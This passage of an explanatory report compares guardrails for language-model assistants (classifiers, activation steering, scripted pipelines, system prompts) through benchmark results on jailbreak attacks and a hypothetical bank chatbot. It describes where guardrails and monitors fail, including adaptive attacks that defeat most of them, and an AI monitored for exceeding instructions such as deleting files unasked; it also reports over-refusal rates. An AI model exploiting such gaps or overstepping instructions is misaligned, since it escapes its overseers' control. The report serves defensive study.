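Microsoft's Azure service averaged 0.961 on the harmless sets but only 0.368 on the attacks, which is consistent with it flagging very little. GPT-4o with a short instruction scored 0.967 on the harmless sets and 0.795 on the attacks, and took about a second per check. A small classifier from Vijil scored 0.882 and 0.825 in less than a tenth of a second.

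Asking the general-purpose models to reason step by step had mixed effects. Compared with an equally detailed instruction that didn't ask for reasoning, it raised the average on attacks from 0.885 to 0.920 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0.820 to 0.878 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but lowered it from 0.860 to 0.848 for GPT-4o and from 0.877 to 0.830 for Mistral Large. All four models took two to five times as long to respond.

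In Kumar and colleagues' tests, NeMo Guardrails, running on GPT-4o mini, averaged 0.929 on attacks and 0.862 on harmless prompts. Its delay of 0.7 to 1.0 seconds is about what one or two model calls take, so they probably ran only its moderation checks. Used this way, it is a prompted classifier, and the scores don't measure what a script would add.

A service from Enkrypt AI had the highest average on attacks, 0.935, but all five authors work at Enkrypt, and its researchers had also assembled three of the five attack sets. On the other two sets, the service averaged 0.892, while NeMo Guardrails averaged 0.927. The Enkrypt service was still very fast, at about 0.05 seconds per check.

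### Reading activations, rewriting replies and retraining

The third study, *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), covers a wider range of safeguards. It tested five defences against 13 attacks on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Only two are classifiers. Llama Guard reads the text, while Hidden State Guard reads activations, apparently those of a separate model with 7 billion parameters. SelfReminder adds safety instructions to the prompt, and Aligner uses another model to rewrite replies. CircuitBreaker retrains the protected model so that harmful requests disrupt its output, so it is a training method rather than a guardrail in the sense used here.

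Xu and colleagues measured how much each defence reduced the success rate of each attack. For example, a fall from 80% to 20% is a 75% reduction. The table shows the average reduction over the 13 attacks.

| Defence | Average reduction, Mistral | Average reduction, Llama 3 | Extra delay | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfReminder | 31% | 91% | 1.4 seconds | None |
| Llama Guard | 69% | 58% | 0.8 seconds | 15.3 GB |
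| Hidden State Guard | 88% | 92% | 3.2 seconds | 5.9 GB |
| Aligner | 45% | 39% | 29.7 seconds | 5.9 GB |
| CircuitBreaker | 71% | 77% | 0.2 seconds | Almost none |

On Llama 3, a short reminder did about as well as the best classifier, but on Mistral it was the weakest defence. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to Mistral's weaker safety training, since a reminder can only trigger safety behaviour a model has already learned.

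Hidden State Guard had the best average reduction on both models, but it had two clear gaps. The reduction was only 32% on Mistral and 46% on Llama 3 for an attack spread over several turns, and 20% and 49% for harmful requests in other languages. Llama Guard did much better on these requests, with 87% and 72%, so the two classifiers would partly cover each other's gaps.

Some attackers in this study could refine their prompts using the defended system's replies, but none tried to fool a detector that reads activations. Xu and colleagues say such defences still need to be tested against attackers who do. They did not test steering during a reply or a scripted pipeline.

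### Written rules against classifiers on a household robot

The fourth study comes closest to comparing classifiers with structured pipelines, although its assistant controls a simulated robot instead of talking to customers. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the robot 300 harmless household tasks and 300 dangerous ones, such as starting a fire. A language model planned the robot's actions. They used five attacks to disguise the dangerous instructions and could check in the simulator whether harm followed.

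They tested six guardrails. Two are classifiers, three apply written rules to the robot's plan or actions, and one has several language models debate whether an instruction is safe. The rule-based guardrails resemble the agent pipelines described earlier more than a Colang dialogue. These are results for three of the six, with GPT-4o as the planner:

| Guardrail | How it checks | Attacks it interrupted | Attacks that caused harm | Harmless tasks it interrupted | Its own delay per task |
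|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47.7% | – | – |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | A classifier reads the instruction | 60.0% | 20.1% | 2.7% | Under 1 second |
| AgentSpec | Code applies fixed rules before each action | 19.5% | 35.6% | 3.4% | Almost none |
| RoboSafe | A language model writes and applies rules before each action | 92.8% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 22.8 seconds |

RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but it interrupted harmless tasks almost as often as attacks. Interrupting 92% of all tasks at random would have produced nearly the same two interruption rates. The robot completed 11% of the harmless tasks with RoboSafe, 64% with AgentSpec and 65% without a guardrail.

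The study counts both AgentSpec and RoboSafe as rule-based, but at run time AgentSpec only compares text and object states, while RoboSafe has a language model reason about every action, which explains the 23 seconds. The bank's rules would differ in the same way. Ordinary code can enforce a rule that forbids transfers above a fixed sum, but a rule against personal investment advice needs a model to interpret the conversation. Moving the advice rule into a pipeline would still require that interpretation, which takes time and compute and can be mistaken.

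The study describes a three-way trade-off between protection, usefulness and speed, and no guardrail was best on every measure. When Llama Guard checked the robot's plan, giving it a picture of the room raised the share of attacks it missed from 44% to 66% but lowered its false-positive rate from 21.7% to 11.7%. The effect was much like raising the threshold for flagging a plan. The trade-off is less severe for some designs than for others. When Llama Guard read only the instruction, it did better than AgentSpec on both attacks and harmless tasks, although it needed more computation.

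When RoboGuard, another rule-based system, rejects a plan, it sends it back to the planner for a safer one instead of ending the task. It interrupted 18% of attacks, and the share that caused harm fell from 47.7% to 23.9%. The study's explanation is replanning, but interventions in 18% of attacks can account for at most 18 points of that 23.8-point drop. Either the count of interventions misses some replanned tasks or something else in the set-up also reduced harm.

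The attacks targeted the planner rather than the guardrails, though one refined its prompts over ten rounds. The protection figures could therefore be too high for an attacker who knows which guardrail is in place.

### Steering against blocking, with the same detector

A fair test of steering against a classifier would use the same protected model, attacks and harmless prompts for both. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) includes a narrower test of this kind in an appendix, where both systems use the same detector to flag harmful prompts. When the detector flags a prompt, one system steers the model towards refusal and the other returns a fixed refusal.

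The two had the same attack success rate. It was 0% for the fixed refusal, which leaves no room for steering to do better. On a set of especially difficult harmless prompts, they also made nearly the same number of mistakes. For every 1,000 of these prompts:

- The model refused 325 without any guardrail.
- The detector wrongly flagged 210, of which the model would have refused about 60 anyway.
- The fixed refusal therefore brought the total to 475.
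- Steering made the model refuse about 197 of the 210 and answer the other 13, for a total of about 463.

Almost all the extra refusals came from the detector's mistakes, and the choice of response changed the outcome for about one prompt in 80. Steering let the model answer a few harmless requests that the detector had flagged. For a bank, that benefit might not justify the access and testing that steering needs.

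Neither this test nor the steering studies described earlier show how steering compares with a separate guard model such as WildGuard. Those studies mainly compare their methods with other steering methods or with training and prompting. Tran and colleagues, for example, compared BarrierSteer with safety reminders in the prompt. On Llama 2 7B, the reminders cut the success of an adaptive attack from 72% to 2%, about as much as BarrierSteer did. But the reminders also more than halved the model's accuracy in mathematics and raised wrong refusals on XSTest from 42% to 68%, compared with 43% for BarrierSteer.

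*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) attempted a broader comparison of fixed steering, CAST, AlphaSteer and probe-triggered steering, and also tested Llama Guard 3. In November 2026, Mitra added a note saying that errors in the evaluation code left the results unsupported. The shared-detector test is therefore the most direct evidence, and it supports a conclusion about responses more than about steering as a whole.

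### Detecting a problem and responding to it

Every selective guardrail has to detect whether a message or reply is a problem and then act on the result. The shared-detector test separates these two steps, and the families differ mostly in the second.

A classifier only detects, and the application supplies the response. CAST, a steering method, uses a condition vector as its detector. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes another steering method, SafeSwitch, which uses a probe to determine when to push the model towards refusing. NeMo Guardrails detects an investment question by matching it to a standard phrase, which is in effect classification with one label per phrase.

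Detection and steering are especially closely linked for activations, because the same direction can be used for both. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a direction from examples without a behaviour to examples with it. For example, if the average activations are (1, 1) when a model complies and (2, 5) when it refuses, the direction is the difference, (1, 4).

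A developer can use the direction (1, 4) as a probe by multiplying the activations by it, number by number, and adding the results. The compliant average scores 1 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 5, and the refusing average scores 1 × 2 + 4 × 5 = 22, so a threshold of 13.5 would separate them. The developer can also steer with the direction by adding it to the activations, which moves the compliant average onto the refusing one. A direction that works well as a probe may still work poorly for steering, so a developer has to test each use separately.

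Some methods have no explicit detector. AlphaSteer makes near-zero corrections for harmless prompts, which amounts to a gradual form of detection. Adding a refusal vector to every prompt involves no detection, and it led most of the models described earlier to refuse many harmless requests.

As the bank's CAST example showed, a better detector can correct wrong refusals, but curt refusals require changing the response itself. ALTSTEER aims to do this by replacing flat refusals with constructive alternatives. The model still generates the wording, however, whereas a script can set it in advance.

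Steering is more attractive when no fixed reply would fit. Suppose a customer asks for a comparison of three kinds of savings product, and the assistant starts to favour one. A scripted referral would discard a mostly useful answer. Steering could in principle keep the comparison and remove the recommendation, though the tests described so far mostly measured refusals rather than partial corrections like this.

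### Combining guardrails

Because detection and response are separate, developers can mix parts from different families. NeMo Guardrails can call a guard model and use its output to choose a scripted reply. A text classifier could replace CAST's condition vector and turn on the steering. Anthropic's production system combines two classifiers, using a probe to decide which exchanges need a check that takes more compute.

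For the bank, a plausible design starts with a guard model that has separate categories for forgery and investment advice. The application blocks forgery requests and sends requests for investment advice to the script that offers an adviser. Another check scans each reply for recommendations. If the bank ran its own model, it could add a probe with almost no extra compute. If it also used steering, a probe on layers after the steering would receive altered activations and might need retraining.

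Combining detectors can improve protection if they miss different attacks. A system that blocks a prompt when either Llama Guard or Hidden State Guard flags it must do at least as well on each fixed attack as the better of the two. Taking the better figure for each attack from Xu and colleagues' results gives a rough minimum average reduction of 93% on Mistral, compared with 88% for Hidden State Guard alone. Attackers who adapted to the pair might succeed more often, and Xu and colleagues leave tests of combined defences to future work.

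False positives also add up, as the earlier example of five stacked checks showed. The increase depends on how the application combines the verdicts. Suppose the bank has two detectors with independent errors, each with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and 100 of a million messages are harmful.

| Rule for blocking | Harmful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One detector flags, with no second detector | 80 | about 10,000 |
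| Either of the two flags | 96 | about 19,900 |
| Both flag | 64 | about 100 |

Blocking a message when either detector flags it catches 16 more harmful messages than using one detector, but wrongly turns away almost 10,000 more customers. Blocking only when both detectors flag it nearly eliminates wrong refusals but misses more than a third of the harmful messages.

In practice, the two detectors' errors will overlap. A customer who asks how the bank spots forged documents might easily trigger both. If one in ten of each detector's false flags fell on a message the other also wrongly flagged, the strictest rule would block about 1,000 harmless messages instead of 100.

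The bank can also vary its response with the strength of the evidence. It could block a message when both detectors flag it and show a fixed menu of banking topics when only one does. If the detectors' errors are independent, the bank would block 64 of the 100 harmful messages and respond to another 32 with the menu instead of an answer from the model. It would also block about 100 harmless messages and respond to 19,800 with the menu. Customers sent to the menu would lose a few seconds, but they could still choose the right topic, such as reporting a lost card, and get help.

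## Why classifiers are the most widely used

Sreedhar and colleagues say classifiers are the most widely used guardrails because of "their simplicity and effectiveness", but give no usage figures. They were not promoting their own work, since the NeMo Guardrails paper, which they co-wrote, describes a different type of guardrail. Kumar and colleagues call classifiers "the most prevalent in commercial deployments" and name services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, but also give no figures. The guardrails those companies offer, and the ones they run on their own models, are better evidence than either statement.

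### What the cloud services supply

OpenAI's free moderation service scores a text from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories, such as harassment and self-harm. The request for a forged identity document would probably score highly under "illicit", which covers advice on committing illicit acts. No category covers investment advice, so the question about the technology fund would pass.

Businesses can also rent OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, Azure runs every prompt and reply through classifiers that rate hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high in severity. These classifiers cover all the models Microsoft sells directly, except audio models. By default, they filter content rated medium or high. If our bank rented one of the covered models, it would have classifiers in place before it wrote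 its own safety policy.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells Bedrock Guardrails, which combines content filters, word filters, filters for sensitive information and "denied topics" that the developer defines. The bank could make personalised investment advice a denied topic, though it would have to test how well the service distinguishes advice from general information. Google Cloud offers content filters with adjustable thresholds, a screening product called Model Armor, and the option of using its Gemini model as a filter. Most of these tools classify text, but some, such as lists of banned words, apply fixed rules instead.

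### What OpenAI runs on its own models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a cascade that screens all conversations for dangerous help with biology, chemistry or cyberattacks. Fast classifiers first check whether the content concerns one of these subjects. If any of them flags it, a guard model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard reasons about the reply, classifies any threat it involves, and blocks it if the risk is high. A student's question about how vaccines work would probably trigger the classifiers, because the subject is biology, and then pass the guard model. The slow reasoning therefore runs only on conversations about sensitive subjects.

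Some of the fast classifiers read Astra's activations. In higher-risk uses, they can pause a reply while Astra is writing it. The reply stops if a separate check then finds the content harmful, and resumes if not.

Another monitor checks Astra's chain of thought and actions for signs that the model is going beyond the user's instructions, for example by deleting files without being asked. The monitor runs alongside the task instead of approving each step, so OpenAI warns that harm can occur before it intervenes.

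SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested Astra and its biology safeguards together. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. The test can't separate the classifiers' effect from that of Astra's own training.

OpenAI and Anthropic can read and change their own models' activations, so lack of access can't explain why they use classifiers. In the systems they describe, suspicious activations lead to a further check, a block or a switch to another model, rather than a steered reply. But two companies are a small sample, and a company could steer a product's model without disclosing it.

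### What counts as use

These services show that classifiers are widely available, and Azure's filter is on by default, so many applications must be using one. But a default is weak evidence of what developers prefer. A count of applications or screened messages would include every Azure customer who never opened the settings. A count of developers who deliberately chose a classifier would be more informative, but neither NVIDIA's researchers nor Kumar's team provides one.

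System prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives the model before a conversation starts, may be even more common than classifiers. The bank's might include "Do not recommend investments. Offer a licensed adviser instead." This is a guardrail in the broad sense, and Google Cloud lists system instructions among its safety features. Most applications need some instructions anyway, so adding another sentence takes almost no extra work.

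That wouldn't contradict Sreedhar and colleagues, who compared only three families. Unlike a classifier, a system prompt returns no score, and it works only as well as the model follows it, which is why the safety reminders that Xu and colleagues tested helped Llama 3 so much more than Mistral. But a system prompt can change what the model writes, whereas Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* says that the company's filters "act as a barrier" but "don't directly influence the model's behavior". It would make sense for the bank to use both, with the prompt to shape ordinary replies and a classifier to catch the ones that go wrong.

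Classifiers are very probably the most widely used of the three families, given that four large providers supply them and one applies them by default. The explanation for their wide use is harder to accept as stated.

### Easy to attach to any model

A text classifier needs only text, so it works with a model that the developer can reach only through a programming interface. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) describes how to check any text against Amazon's filters without running a model. According to AWS, this also works with other companies' models, including OpenAI's and Google's. The bank could switch from an OpenAI model to Gemini and keep the same checks.

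This is a clear advantage over steering but not over a pipeline, since NeMo Guardrails also needs only ordinary calls to the model. But the filter makes the bank depend on one more service. If Azure's filter is down or too slow, Microsoft lets the request through unfiltered and puts an error message in the response. The bank's software has to check for that message, and the bank has to decide in advance whether to show customers an unchecked reply or make them wait.

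### Updating the guard and the model separately

A developer can improve a separate classifier without retraining the model it protects. This can save a lot of time when someone finds a new jailbreak. Anthropic took this approach in response to the jailbreak that affected Fable 5.

Training a classifier separately from the model can also make the two more effective together. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous biology requests and trains its classifiers separately, so that the two are less likely to share weaknesses. Suppose the model fails to refuse 10% of harmful requests and the classifier misses 20%. If their errors are independent, 2% of harmful requests get past both, but if the classifier misses half of the requests the model fails to refuse, 5% do.

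Classifiers that read activations lose some of this independence, because OpenAI has to retrain and retune them for each model. A hosted classifier can also change without the developer doing anything. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns that policies based on its scores may need recalibrating. If the bank blocked messages that scored above 0.7 for "illicit" and an upgrade lowered every score by 0.1, a request that used to score 0.75 would score 0.65 and pass. To notice the change, the bank would need to rerun a fixed set of test messages regularly.

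### One setting for the balance of errors

A classifier's threshold is easy to explain to a manager who knows nothing about language models. CAST needs several settings besides a threshold, and NeMo's yes-or-no checks have no threshold to adjust.

However, changing the threshold can't correct a rule that doesn't fit the application. Müller (2025) complained on Microsoft's support forum that Azure's filter was blocking transcripts of psychiatric sessions, which licensed clinicians needed for their records. Patients in those sessions talk about self-harm, so the classifier may have recognised the subject correctly. The filter wrongly treated a clinical record like any other text about self-harm. A more permissive threshold might suit an application that only clinicians use, but in a public chatbot it would also let through material that the filter should block.

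In another thread, Rehman (2025) reported that messages containing customers' personal information were failing. A moderator from Microsoft's external staff blamed the default filters and suggested creating custom ones. Our bank could easily have the same problem, because customers who have lost a card tend to type their names and account numbers.

A single setting is also crude when users have different needs. OpenAI gives vetted security professionals a more permissive version of Astra, called Daybreak Blue. In tests of whether the model could show that a software flaw was exploitable, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks with its default safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Those safeguards include trained refusals as well as classifiers, so the classifiers may not account for most of the difference. OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its checks could interrupt legitimate work,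 including tasks that don't appear directly related to cybersecurity.

### Tests before release, and what they leave out

The bank could send 2,000 labelled messages through a text classifier and calculate its recall and false-positive rate without running the assistant. To test steering, it would have to generate replies, judge them and check that the model could still do its other tasks. To test a pipeline, it would need whole conversations, since a script can fail at any step.

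Someone has to label the messages, though. Two people spending 30 seconds each on all 2,000 messages would need about 33 hours in total, plus time to settle their disagreements. For the investment rule, both would have to know what legally counts as advice. OpenAI tested its misuse monitor on borderline cases from real traffic, conversations supplied by its investigators and synthetic examples, and had specialists in biology and cybersecurity validate them. Buying a classifier doesn't remove this work. Microsoft trained and tested its harm filters in eight languages but still tells customers to do their own testing.

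Good results on ordinary messages are also a poor guide to how well a classifier handles attacks. The following F1 scores come from Kumar and colleagues. They weighted F1 by the number of examples of each kind, so even a set with only harmless prompts has a score.

| Service | Average on attacks | Worst attack set | Average on harmless prompts | Worst harmless set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 0.368 | 0.010 | 0.961 | 0.811 |
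| OpenAI moderation | 0.657 | 0.432 | 0.941 | 0.863 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.875 | 0.785 | 0.706 | 0.112 |
| NeMo Guardrails, as a prompted check | 0.929 | 0.840 | 0.862 | 0.640 |

Azure and OpenAI's moderation service had the two lowest average scores on attacks of the 22 set-ups in the study, yet Kumar's team names both as examples of the most prevalent approach. Developers are therefore unlikely to use them for their strength against attacks. Amazon's service did much better on attacks but very badly on one collection of harmless prompts.

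The comparison is somewhat unfair to the companies' services because one of the attack sets consists of attempts to override a model's instructions, which OpenAI's 13 categories don't cover. The companies may also have improved their services since 2025. Most of the bank's customers won't attack the system, so a service that rarely interferes with harmless messages is still useful. But the attacks in this comparison were fixed in advance, and the best adaptive attack in the tests by Wang and colleagues usually defeated nearly every guardrail.

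Classifiers that hold up better under attack are much less simple. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red-teaming of Astra and its safeguards used 200,000 GPU-hours, or nearly 23 years on a single GPU. Anthropic's production system took several redesigns and thousands of hours of human red-teaming. The two reasons Sreedhar and colleagues give therefore seldom both apply fully to the same product, because the default filter on a cloud service is simple for the customer, while the most robust classifiers depend on specialists who keep attacking and repairing them.

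### A record that people can review

Classifiers can leave a record each time they flag something. OpenAI recommends using the category scores for logs, audit trails and human review queues, and tells developers to treat them as signals for their own policy instead of blocking automatically. Developers can also use these records to find patterns that aren't visible in a single message. One question about forged documents could come from a worried customer, but ten from the same account in an evening deserve attention. For Astra, OpenAI uses such patterns to decide whether to review, restrict or ban an account.

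Other guardrails can keep records too. A NeMo pipeline can log which script ran, and CAST's condition produces a score for every prompt, but a classifier's log is easier to use, mainly because its categories usually match the written policy. However, Model Armor customers have to turn on logging before they can see the screening results, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*.

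A flag isn't proof of a violation either. OpenAI warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it mentions the harmful subject, a mistake that WildGuard's separate refusal label helps to avoid. Flags can also arrive too late to block a reply. If an application displays a reply as the model writes it, OpenAI's moderation scores arrive only after the reply is complete. The bank could use them to review a bad recommendation later, but the customer would already have read it.

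### Blocking a reply is easier than repairing it

A classifier leaves the application to decide how to handle flagged text. On Azure, a flagged prompt produces an error, and a flagged reply usually comes back empty or stops partway through. The bank's developers would have to write a more helpful message to show instead.

Some services can change a small part of a reply and leave the rest alone. AWS's *Use Guardrails for safeguarding generative AI applications* gives the example of a reply about a medical appointment that included the patient's health insurance number, which Bedrock Guardrails replaced with a placeholder. This works because the number is a separate piece of text and the reply is still useful without it. It wouldn't work for "With $20,000 and ten years to go, I'd put most of it in the technology fund," because masking the fund's name would still leave a recommendation to invest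 most of the money.

The application can also ask the model to try again, as Guardrails AI does, and check the new version. This takes longer and may fail again, but the objection then applies more to classifiers used alone than to applications built around them. Blocking is also enough for many applications, including the bank's, since no part of a forgery guide is worth keeping.

### Choosing what vendors sell

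Developers may use classifiers simply because cloud providers supply them. Azure turns them on by default, and a small company with no safety specialists has good reason to leave them on. If that is why classifiers are popular, their popularity is poor evidence that they are effective.

But simplicity is more convincing as an explanation for the providers' own choice of classifiers. A cloud company that serves banks, games studios and hospitals with dozens of models can put the same classifier in front of every model. Google Cloud says its content filters work independently of the Gemini models. Google would have to fit a steering vector to each model, and it can't write a dialogue script for a bank whose products and procedures it doesn't know. Classifiers are the easiest guardrail to sell to customers the provider knows little about, which may explain more of their popularity than any advantage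 in accuracy.

Providers' classifiers have gaps because they cover categories that most customers share, such as violence and self-harm. Each business has to define the rules that are specific to it.

### When the bank should use something else

A classifier is the natural choice for the forgery request because the rule is common, the response is a refusal, and someone may want to review the record later.

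The question about the technology fund suits a scripted pipeline better. A classifier could recognise the question, but something else would have to offer a call with the adviser and book it. A pipeline also suits rules about order, such as checking a customer's identity before changing their phone number. Ordinary code is enough for exact rules, such as a limit on transfers. Scripts make less sense for an assistant that answers questions on any subject, since most messages would match none of them and still require the extra model calls.

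Steering has a narrower role, because it would suit the bank only if the bank ran its own model and wanted to change a reply instead of replacing it. One example is the comparison of savings products that starts to favour one of them. Scripted replies could not cover every combination of products, but the bank would have to test for itself whether steering can remove the recommendation and keep the rest of the comparison.

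Memory could be another reason to choose steering, if the bank wanted an assistant that ran offline on customers' phones. A steering vector would easily fit on a phone, while a large guard model might not. However, a probe with a fixed refusal would be nearly as small and easier to test. If the bank did choose steering, it should include interest calculations in its tests, because CAST failed on mathematics problems in one study.
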